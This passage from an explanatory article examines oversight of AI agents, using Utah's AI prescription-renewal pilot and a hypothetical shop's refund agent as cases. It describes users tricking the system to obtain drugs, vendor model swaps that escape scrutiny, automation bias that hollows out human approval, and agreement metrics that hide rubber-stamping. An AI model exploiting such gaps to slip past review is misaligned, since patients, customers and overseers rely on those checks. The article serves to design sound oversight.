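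The renewal pilot has to deal with hostile users too. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes the concern that people with substance use disorders could manipulate the system to get drugs. The pilot excludes pain medicines and ADHD drugs, so users can't get those by tricking it. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board still sent a letter of concern about the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

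Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", TechTarget reports. Once a state has accepted a system, the vendor may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than the original received. If Nolla replaced its model after the 500th patient, the 0.6% bound would apply only to the old model, and the new one might go straight to the 10% sample.

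### Does human approval still work at higher volume?

The first stage of the acne pilot involves at most about 25 patients a week, so the doctors should have time to read each case. The shop's staff would have much less time for each refund. Approving 2,500 refunds a day at two minutes each would take 83 hours, the work of more than ten people. At 20 seconds each, it would take 14 hours, but staff would barely have time to open the order and compare the amounts.

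Approving the agent's actions also becomes more monotonous as the agent improves. If one refund in 1,000 is wrong, an employee who checks 250 a day will come across a mistake about once every four working days. Pan, Hong and Xie list automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily, as one of the human causes of failure in AI systems.

The approval records may not show that staff have stopped checking, because someone who approves everything agrees with the agent 100% of the time. Any agreement target has this weakness, including Utah's 95%, although using two independent doctors makes it less likely that both will miss the same mistake.

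The shop can measure how carefully its staff check refunds by adding fake ones with known mistakes to the queue and blocking their payment in code. If staff catch 18 of 20 in January and 11 of 20 in June, their checks have probably become weaker, even if they still approve the same share of refunds.

Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed save experts time by having a model grader rate its confidence in each result. Experts review only the low-confidence results and a random sample of the rest. If the grader is confident in a wrong result, experts won't see it unless it falls in the sample. The shop can't rely on the agent's own confidence either, given the Princeton results.

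The shop could instead choose which cases to review by how much damage a mistake would do. The agent could pay small refunds automatically, within the daily cap, and staff could check a sample afterwards. Every late claim and change of delivery address would wait for approval. If there were 100 of these cases a day and each took ten minutes to review, they would take about 17 hours of staff time, or roughly two people's work.
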